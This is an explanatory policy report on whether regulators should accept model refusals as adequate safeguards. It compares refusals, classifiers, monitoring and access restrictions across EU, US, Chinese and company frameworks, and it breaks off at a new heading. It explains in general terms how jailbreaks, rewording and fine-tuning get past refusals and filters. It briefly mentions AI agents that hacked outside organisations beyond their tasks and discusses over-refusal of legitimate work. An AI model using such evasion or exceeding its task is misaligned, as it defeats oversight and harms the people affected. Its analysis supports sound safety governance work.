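# Whether AI regulation should accept model refusals as adequate safeguards

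## What refusals, filters and access restrictions are

A few governments have begun to place legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of these duties concern severe misuse, such as getting a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Suppose a law requires a developer to have "adequate safeguards" without defining the phrase, and the developer gives the regulator test results in which its model refused almost every dangerous request. The regulator must decide whether this is enough, or whether the developer must also limit who can use the model and what they can do with it.

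Much of the disagreement about safeguards comes from people using the word for different things. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request, as it learned to do in training. A safety classifier, or filter, is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Both are behavioural safeguards, because they work by assessing the content of a request or an answer. An access restriction is an enforced limit on who can use a model, or on which functions they can use, regardless of what they ask. Developers often pair access restrictions with a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model or functions withheld from the public.

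The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, makes nearly the same distinction. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, "system safeguards" stop someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, and "access safeguards" keep that person out altogether. The institute adds "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other two working as new attacks appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also counts measures that prevent a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, chiefly by removing material from its training data. Such measures are hard to use in biology or cybersecurity, where the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a doctor or a network engineer.

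### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a model for an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to break in, for a program that hospitals run. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's servers and users reach it over the internet. The developer can therefore check requests before they reach the model and responses before they reach the user.

The server first checks whether the user has logged in, whether the account has permission to use the model, and whether the developer has banned the account. The software applies a fixed rule, comparing the account's identifier with a list and returning yes or no. Any judgement happened earlier, when somebody decided to put the account on the list. That decision may involve little more than a sign-up form for a public model, while for a restricted one, staff may check the applicant's identity, intended work and security practices.

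An input classifier then checks the text of the request. The Frontier Model Forum describes several types, including ordinary language models instructed to label harmful text, models trained specially for the task, and "probes", which are small detectors that work on the main model's internal activity. Each type typically produces a score, and the system blocks the request if the score passes a fixed cut-off. The score is a learned judgement about content, even where the developer starts from written rules. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, wrote plain-language rules for what its classifiers should allow and forbid, used them to generate artificial examples, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The trained classifiers approximate the rules and sometimes depart from them.

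If the request gets through, the main model processes it and may refuse. Developers train refusals by showing the model examples of requests it should decline, and by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems rate as better. The refusal is again a learned judgement about content, but it can draw on the whole conversation, including users' claims about themselves, such as "I test security for this hospital", which the model usually cannot check. As the Frontier Model Forum put it, current training methods change behaviour at the surface and leave the underlying capabilities in place.

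An output classifier checks the model's answer. In some systems it does this while the model is still producing the answer, and can cut it off partway. It makes the same kind of learned judgement as the input classifier, but it judges the answer instead of the request, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless.

In the last step, after the model has answered, the developer searches stored records, with automated tools and sometimes human reviewers, for patterns of use that no single request would reveal. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. A developer that finds misuse can end the session, ban the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. A ban turns the learned judgement back into a fixed rule, because the account check rejects that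 account from then on. It does nothing about an exploit the user already has, and it is less effective the easier it is to open a new account.

### Why wording matters to one kind of check and not the other

Classifiers and refusals share a weakness because developers train both on a finite set of examples, while people can write an unlimited variety of requests. The system may misjudge text unlike its examples, and attackers choose what text to send. They can add a false explanation, see how the system responds, and try again. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its behavioural safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests instead of one or a few. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its models, that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

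Developers can compensate by lowering the cut-off so that the classifier blocks anything that is not clearly safe. Anthropic calls the additional range of blocked requests a "safety margin". Many jailbreaks then succeed only on requests that were probably harmless anyway. The lower cut-off also causes over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, which affects people doing ordinary work.

A permission check doesn't depend on the prompt's text, so no wording can change its result. People do get past such checks by stealing a login, which is an attack on credentials, or by lying on an application, which is an attack on vetting.

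Because the permission check ignores the text of requests, it passes everything a user sends once the developer has admitted them. An employee of a vetted security firm may test a client's network with the client's permission on Monday and break into a competitor's on Tuesday. The account is equally valid on both days, so only monitoring and the other behavioural safeguards, which examine what the employee is doing, can detect the difference.

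Restricting a model's functions narrows this gap somewhat. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run a restricted model in the background. Customers receive a fixed type of output, such as a suggested repair for a code flaw, and cannot type instructions to the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic and its partners still use other measures to verify that the model stays within its task.

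### One model, two releases

Anthropic used both approaches on June 9, 2026, when it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Anthropic judged that the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could give malicious users substantial help that they could not get from other available tools. It therefore protected Fable 5 with strong classifiers, and it lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5 but limited access to vetted partners.

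When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system tells the user. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. The burden fell very unevenly, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate biologists with legitimate questions.

Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests by how clearly their content reveals their purpose. It prohibited uses such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders, and classed work such as debugging as benign. Between these categories are two grades of "dual use" work, which serves both attackers and defenders. The hospital exploit belongs to the high-risk grade. Security professionals routinely write exploits to test systems they are authorised to test, while criminals write them to break in. Anthropic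 distinguishes the two by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A request does not reliably contain either fact, so Anthropic chose to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better controls to limit access to "known good actors". A partner with access to Mythos 5 can do this work because Anthropic has already asked who the partner is.

The division between Fable 5 as the behavioural product and Mythos 5 as the restricted one is only approximate. Fable 5 also had accounts and bans, and the 30-day retention of records applied to both models. Anthropic planned to lift safeguards by subject, so that approved biologists would get the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cybersecurity safeguards still on. In June 2026 the company suspended both models for everyone because a US order barred foreign nationals from using them and its access checks could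 not reliably verify nationality in real time.

As of November 2026, the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page lists separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. According to the page, records are kept for 30 days by default, with an exception for some verified security customers who already had a no-retention agreement. On one test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The company attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, users whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards, so an access check is used to correct the errors of a behavioural one.

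### Three versions of the question

Whether a regulator should accept "refusals" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

Taken literally, this report's question is whether trained refusals are enough by themselves. Developers' own practice suggests that they are not for models with dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum members typically combine several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide, likewise concluded that the limits of individual safeguards may make such layering necessary. The literal question still matters for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and modify them. The account check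 and the classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect downloaded copies. Those copies keep the trained refusals, but whoever downloads the model can remove them with further training.

A broader version of the question is whether refusals, classifiers and monitoring are enough together. Fable 5 relies on the assumption that they can be. The question is largely empirical. The answer depends on how much skill and time a determined person needs to get through, what they gain if they do, how soon the developer notices, and whether the layers fail separately. If two layers each miss one dangerous request in 100, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. But if the same disguise gets past both, the pair may do no better than one layer alone. Attackers look for such disguises, so a regulator cannot simply multiply the developer's miss rates for each layer.

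The broadest version of the question is whether any behavioural safeguard could be enough, however good it became. Even a classifier that never misread a request would treat an authorised tester and a criminal alike if they sent it the same words. The developer could block both and lose the tester's work, or serve both and help the criminal. To serve only the tester, the developer would need reliable information about the person or their authority to do the work. Behavioural safeguards can prevent a great deal of misuse by blocking a whole subject, but it is hard to dispute that judging content alone cannot stop bad uses and keep good ones when the two look identical. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous requests are of that kind, and on how much legitimate work a regulator will allow developers to block in the public version of a model.

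It is easy to mistake evidence about one set of safeguards for evidence about another. Jailbreaking a model that has only its trained refusals provides weak evidence about a system with four further checks around it. Similarly, a developer whose classifiers survive testing has not shown that access restrictions are unnecessary, especially if the classifiers survive by blocking work that only a restricted release can offer.

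### Three kinds of rule

The wording of the legal duty also affects what the regulator in the opening example can do with the test results. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, names the measure a firm must take. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

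If a prescriptive rule required developers to train their models to refuse, refusal test results would largely prove compliance, even if a skilled user could easily get around the refusals. Under a performance-based rule, the results would count only to the extent that the tests resembled what a real attacker would try. Under a management-based rule, the regulator would first check which risks the developer's plan identified, why the developer considered refusals sufficient to address them, and whether it followed the plan. Coglianese and Lazer found that management-based regulation can work well where firms differ and regulators have trouble measuring results. Both conditions apply to AI developers, and *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for regulating them this way.

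## What laws and voluntary frameworks now accept

Most current rules on severe misuse are management-based, so the developer chooses its own safeguards. The more detailed texts include both refusals and access restrictions, usually in the same list, and none explicitly ranks one above the other. China's standard instead counts refusals and sets a pass mark.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention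 refusals or access restrictions.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that developers may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. The Code matters even for companies that don't sign, because it informs how the Commission judges other ways of showing compliance, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

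Measure 5.1 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "appropriate" safeguards and gives eight examples. These include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The list ends with "and/or" and a catch-all for new methods, so a developer could use one of these safeguards, several of them, or something else.

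The same measure limits that freedom in two ways. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code's examples of such pressure are jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (further training that removes a model's refusals). Developers must also consider how they release the model. Refusals would therefore be hard to defend as the only safeguard for an open-weight model with a dangerous capability. The Code's examples of staged access include not publishing the parameters at first.

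The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer whose refusals and filters already reduce the risk far enough could argue that vetting users is unnecessary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could reply that, under another of the Code's principles, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. That reply gets stronger as more developers reserve their most dangerous functions for vetted users. The Code also encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but it sets no limit on over-refusal.

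### How the EU's "acceptable risk" test affects the choice

The choice of safeguard therefore depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer also sets that test. Under Measure 4.1, it defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do and justifies how it will use them. Suppose a developer sets a tier for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. When a model reaches that tier, the developer must decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainties, such as the chance that people will get around the safeguards.

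If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the developer from going ahead. The developer must hold the model back, restrict its release or withdraw it, as necessary, and then improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Restricting release is therefore both an ordinary option under Measure 5.1 and a fallback when other safeguards fall short. This is the closest the Code comes to ranking safeguards, but it has limited practical effect because the developer makes the first judgement about whether they have fallen short.

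The Code requires developers to test safeguards, including under attack, more broadly and deeply the more the decision to release depends on them. If a company offers an exploit-writing model to everyone and relies on refusals and filters to stop criminals, its whole case for release depends on those safeguards. It would need extensive adversarial tests, and a high refusal rate on a fixed list of dangerous requests would not be enough.

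The Code has separate rules for measuring what the model can do. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as likely misusers are. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. For most risks, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate under the Code.

The developer puts the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives unredacted by the time the model reaches the market. The developer must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would undermine that explanation. It must also describe each safeguard and its limitations, and list the topics on which the model should refuse. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so officials can see some of what the model did as well as its score. Independent outside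 evaluators must also test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators and explains the choice.

These requirements fit behavioural safeguards better than access restrictions. The Code's examples of attacks on safeguards are jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and it doesn't mention a customer who lies on an application or a thief who uses a customer's login. Evaluations have a similar gap. GovAI found that biological risk evaluations have largely focused on standard public release and have covered trusted access programmes less consistently. This is a weakness if the trusted version refuses fewer requests, because its safety then depends more on vetting.

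GovAI also concluded that the requirements leave developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure is somewhat too strong for companies that signed the Code, which requires them to record key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But they don't have to publish those records, and outsiders see at most a summary.

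### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties it enforces began to apply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an escalating sequence in which the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, and then require changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The firm's WSGR Data Advisor notes that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". A regulation in force since August 10 sets out how the Commission obtains access to a model and selects independent experts, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page explains.

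The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the subjects included "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Of these, monitoring bears most directly on misuse.

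In the best-known inquiries, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing, because it exempts research. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their safety practices.

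These incidents involved agents that went beyond their tasks, not customers who talked a model into helping with a crime, so they give a developer little guidance on whether the AI Office would accept refusals as protection against misuse. They do suggest that the office will not simply accept whatever documents a company offers. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission's inquiry into the Grok chatbot's sexualised images comes under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

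The AI Office has few people to check developers' claims. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. Uuk reported that in November 2026 several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. This fairly describes how the system starts, because the company that trained the model gives the first account of whether its refusals are adequate, although the AI Office can also test the model itself.

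### State laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on safeguards for advanced models, so the binding duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risks, and how it uses outside parties to assess whether those measures work.

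The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, where a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It does not require developers to train refusals or vet users. When a company releases a new model, it must publish any general restrictions on the model's use, but it does not have to impose any.

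A company could therefore comply by writing that it relies on refusals and filters and explaining why. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the company departs from its framework or makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law enforces the company's promises but sets no minimum for them. A firm that promises to vet every user of a dangerous function can be penalized for failing to do so, a risk that a firm with a vaguer framework avoids.

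*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement laws like SB 53, describes the California law as a deliberate response to uncertainty. The state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies a way to verify what they claim. So far, the verification is less developed. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but no public body has to approve a company's safeguards before release. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices still open.

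New York nearly adopted a performance-based rule instead. The legislature's 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) would have required appropriate safeguards and prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". If a developer had relied on refusals alone, a court might have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

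Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law closely follows SB 53. It drops the prohibition and requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet had to defend its safeguards under it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

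### Federal guidance and Executive Order 14409

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, covers misuse more directly in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The second public draft, issued in January 2025, recommends that developers estimate how a model could help malicious users, have expert attackers test its safeguards, and match the safeguards to the risk before release. Its examples of safeguards include training a model to decline harmful requests, detecting and blocking misuse, and limiting who can use certain capabilities. Like the EU's Code, the draft does not rank these options. The guidance is voluntary and nobody checks whether a company follows it, though a company could cite it in a framework under SB 53, which requires the company to describe how it uses national and international standards.

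President Trump's Executive Order 14409 comes closer to favouring access restrictions. The order, dated June 2, 2026, was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3, which applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities, directs agencies to create a classified test of those capabilities and set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

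Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom it can work with officials to select. One purpose of limiting early access is to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals or banks, find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool.

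The order does not mention refusals. It sets no standard for deciding when a covered model is safe enough for the public, and it does not require the limited period to last any particular time. The classified test measures what the model can do, not whether its safeguards work, so a model might qualify as a covered frontier model or fall below the threshold whether its filters are strong or weak.

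Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden, note that there are no penalties for staying out, but that a company that does so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. This puts pressure on companies that sell to the government, but it gives officials no legal basis for rejecting a developer's safeguards. The June directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 rested on export controls, a separate power.

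The agencies finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it as of September. So outsiders could not tell whether it had officials examine refusals and filters, or what officials would do if they found them weak.

### China's refusal count

China's rules for public chatbots focus on the content of their answers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, TC260-003, that specified what to assess and included a refusal test. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and keeps that test. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but companies have a strong reason to meet it because it is used in registration.

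The test uses two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The service must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. If the assessor draws 300 from each bank, the service can answer up to 15 forbidden questions and refuse up to 15 permitted ones and still pass.

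This test is cheap to run, its result is easy to compare with the pass mark, and a company cannot pass by refusing everything. The limit on over-refusal is especially useful because none of the European or American texts contains one. A cautious developer would be tempted to block whole topics, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, but its model would then fail because many of the permitted questions concern these sensitive subjects.

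The score measures how often the service declines a sample of prewritten questions, not how hard it is to get a forbidden answer. If each rewording of a failed request had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker's chance on each one may be much higher or lower than 5%. The test can't show what that chance is, because a service that resists weeks of attack could get the same score as one that fails as soon as somebody changes the wording.

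The service provider also builds the question banks and must keep them up to date, so it could train the model on similar questions. A high score might then reflect familiarity with the bank. Independent questions that the provider has never seen would be better evidence, and regulators can put their own questions to a service during registration.

Counting refusals treats every mistake as equal, so a model that answered 15 mildly offensive questions would get the same score as one that gave 15 sets of usable instructions for an attack. The forbidden bank also mostly covers other harms. The 2024 document required at least 20 questions on each of 17 types of risk, including inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism, spreading obscenity and various kinds of discrimination. It separately told companies to pay attention to the possible use of AI in making malware and biological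 or chemical weapons, but these were not among the 17 types. Passing the test therefore reveals little about the capabilities that most concern the EU, California or the NSA.

The test also does not involve the user's identity, so the hospital exploit would be forbidden or permitted for everyone, depending on which question bank it was in. Elsewhere, the 2024 document did include a limited access measure, which required providers to take steps such as suspending service for anyone who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. That can stop a persistent user only if the filter recognises the attempts.

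### What the developers' own frameworks require

SB 53 and the EU's Code both rely on frameworks that the companies write, so those frameworks largely determine what the legal duties mean in practice. The companies present them that way too. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before EU enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code.

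The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capabilities, it also needs safeguards during development.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company could argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would detect and stop them, or that only trustworthy people have access. This comes closer than any of the laws to treating refusals and vetting as alternative arguments that need different evidence, such as red-team results for refusals and checks of the users for vetting.

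Under OpenAI's framework, staff set out the evidence in a report, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it, and the company's leadership decides. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A regulator that enforced the framework as written would therefore hold OpenAI to a standard that the company could lower in response to a competitor's weaker safeguards.

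Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before a model with certain dangerous capabilities becomes generally available. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Possible safeguards include safety training, account moderation, jailbreak detection and user verification, which the framework does not rank. The company tests how well the safeguards would work against realistic threats, and an internal governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. The requirement applies to general availability, so the company can release the model to a small group of users first.

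Anthropic has moved away from fixed requirements. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, each capability threshold triggered a set standard of protection. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological or chemical weapons. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The policy called for defence in depth and allowed versions with fewer safeguards for vetted users.

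Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now relies more on regular Risk Reports, in which the company describes its models' capabilities, the main threats and the safeguards in place, and assesses the remaining risk. The rewrite also removed a commitment to pause if the necessary protections were not ready, regardless of what competitors did. The new approach can account for how several safeguards work together better than a fixed list can, but it gives outside readers fewer definite requirements to check a release against.

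All three frameworks allow companies to limit access to vetted users, but none requires this whenever a model passes a threshold. A company can release the model to the public if its own decision-makers accept the evidence for refusals, filters and monitoring. California can penalise a company that ignores its own framework, and the AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning.

### The instruments compared

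| Instrument | Legal force | Refusals and access restrictions | Ranking | Proof | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Act binding; Code voluntary | Code lists both as examples | None, but restricting release is a fallback if risk is unacceptable | Model Report, tests of safeguards under attack, usually outside evaluation | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Requires neither; general use restrictions must be disclosed | None | Published framework and a report on each new model | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
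| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Requires neither | None | Published framework and incident reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary; second draft January 2025 | Lists both as examples | None; safeguards should match the risk | Risk estimates and expert attack tests | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Provides for trusted partners; silent on refusals | None stated, but early access is limited | Classified test of cyber capabilities | NSA director decides which models qualify |
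| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used in mandatory registration | Counts refusals; the 2024 document also provided for suspending repeat offenders | None | At least 95% refusal of forbidden questions, at most 5% of permitted ones | Provider or hired assessor, then the authorities |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Company policy | Both, as separate claims about safety | None | Internal report on safeguards | Safety Advisory Group; leadership decides |
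| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Company policy | Both, as possible safeguards | None | Safety case | Internal governance body |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) | Company policy | Room for both | None | Regular Risk Reports | Company leadership, with outside review in some cases |

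## The case for accepting any safeguard that passes its tests

Most of these texts leave the choice of safeguard to the developer. A principled argument for doing so is that a regulator should judge how much risk remains once all of a developer's safeguards are working, regardless of which kind reduced it. A public model that refuses dangerous requests reliably enough would pass, and so would a model that refuses almost nothing if only a few dozen vetted hospitals and banks could use it.

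Anthropic and OpenAI both hold versions of this view, although neither argues that refusals alone are enough. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law, would require companies to adopt "appropriate safeguards" and explain why they have adequately managed the remaining risk. Government evaluators would assess the system as users will get it, with its safeguards on. Coglianese and Crum's argument for management-based regulation of AI also supports this view, because it would let firms choose how to manage risk.

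### Methods change faster than rules

A law that named the best available method in spring 2026 might have been out of date by autumn, because OpenAI's own safeguards changed a good deal that summer. For GPT-5.6, previewed in June, the company added classifiers that work on the model's internal activity. For Astra, a stronger model it was about to release in September, it concentrated on trained refusals and on safeguards that take account of a user's other conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the best GPT-5.6 model.

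Refusals and access restrictions also overlap. OpenAI set Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so what the model refuses depends partly on who is asking. If a law required refusals in one clause and access restrictions in another, it would be unclear which clause this measure satisfied.

The argument from pace works better against a rule that names a type of classifier than against one that tells developers to check who their users are. A duty to vet people before letting them use a model to write exploits would not have gone out of date over the same summer. Neutral rules can also go out of date if nobody keeps their tests current. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that a protection is not robust enough if it works only against a fixed set of known attacks. If so, a regulator's fixed set of test questions is not enough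 either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes making policy repeatedly, starting with the safeguards that already have wide support and strengthening the rules as capabilities change.

### Keeping a model's harmless abilities public

Fable 5 could do far more than find software flaws. Anthropic reported that it scored highest on nearly all the benchmarks the company ran, including tests of software engineering and scientific research. Limiting the whole model to vetted partners would have kept these abilities from everyone else. Anthropic instead chose an unusually wide safety margin in cybersecurity so that the public could use the model's other abilities.

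OpenAI made a similar argument that June, when the US government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. It complied, but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

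Some writers outside the two companies go further. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that a precautionary approach would leave users and businesses dependent on a few firms' paid services, and calls for openness by default. A neutral test might not give its supporters what they want, because the developer of a dangerous open-weight model would struggle to show that little risk remained when users can remove the model's refusals.

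The loss to the public is a strong objection to restricting a whole model, but a much weaker one to restricting particular functions. OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available while reserving advanced cybersecurity work for testers, and later for members of a trusted access programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would stop some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. But people could still use Astra for unrelated work, such as an accountant's spreadsheets.

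### Why nobody can meet a zero-jailbreak standard

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5, apparently because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It wrote that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

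The government's letter gave no detailed reasons, so the zero-jailbreak standard was Anthropic's reading of what officials wanted. The reply is convincing as an argument against that standard, because a test that every public model fails cannot distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

The claim that all releases would stop is too strong, though. Developers could have continued releasing models to vetted partners, because those releases depend much less on resistance to jailbreaks. The impossibility of perfect safeguards also does not show that the existing ones are good enough. A regulator who thought that a single successful jailbreak could be catastrophic might accept everything Anthropic wrote about jailbreaks and still conclude that the most dangerous functions do not belong in a public model.

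Anthropic answers that safeguards need not make jailbreaks impossible. It tried to make narrow jailbreaks unhelpful to attackers and universal ones very difficult to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down any that succeeded. Whether this is enough depends on how well the layers work together.

### How imperfect layers add up

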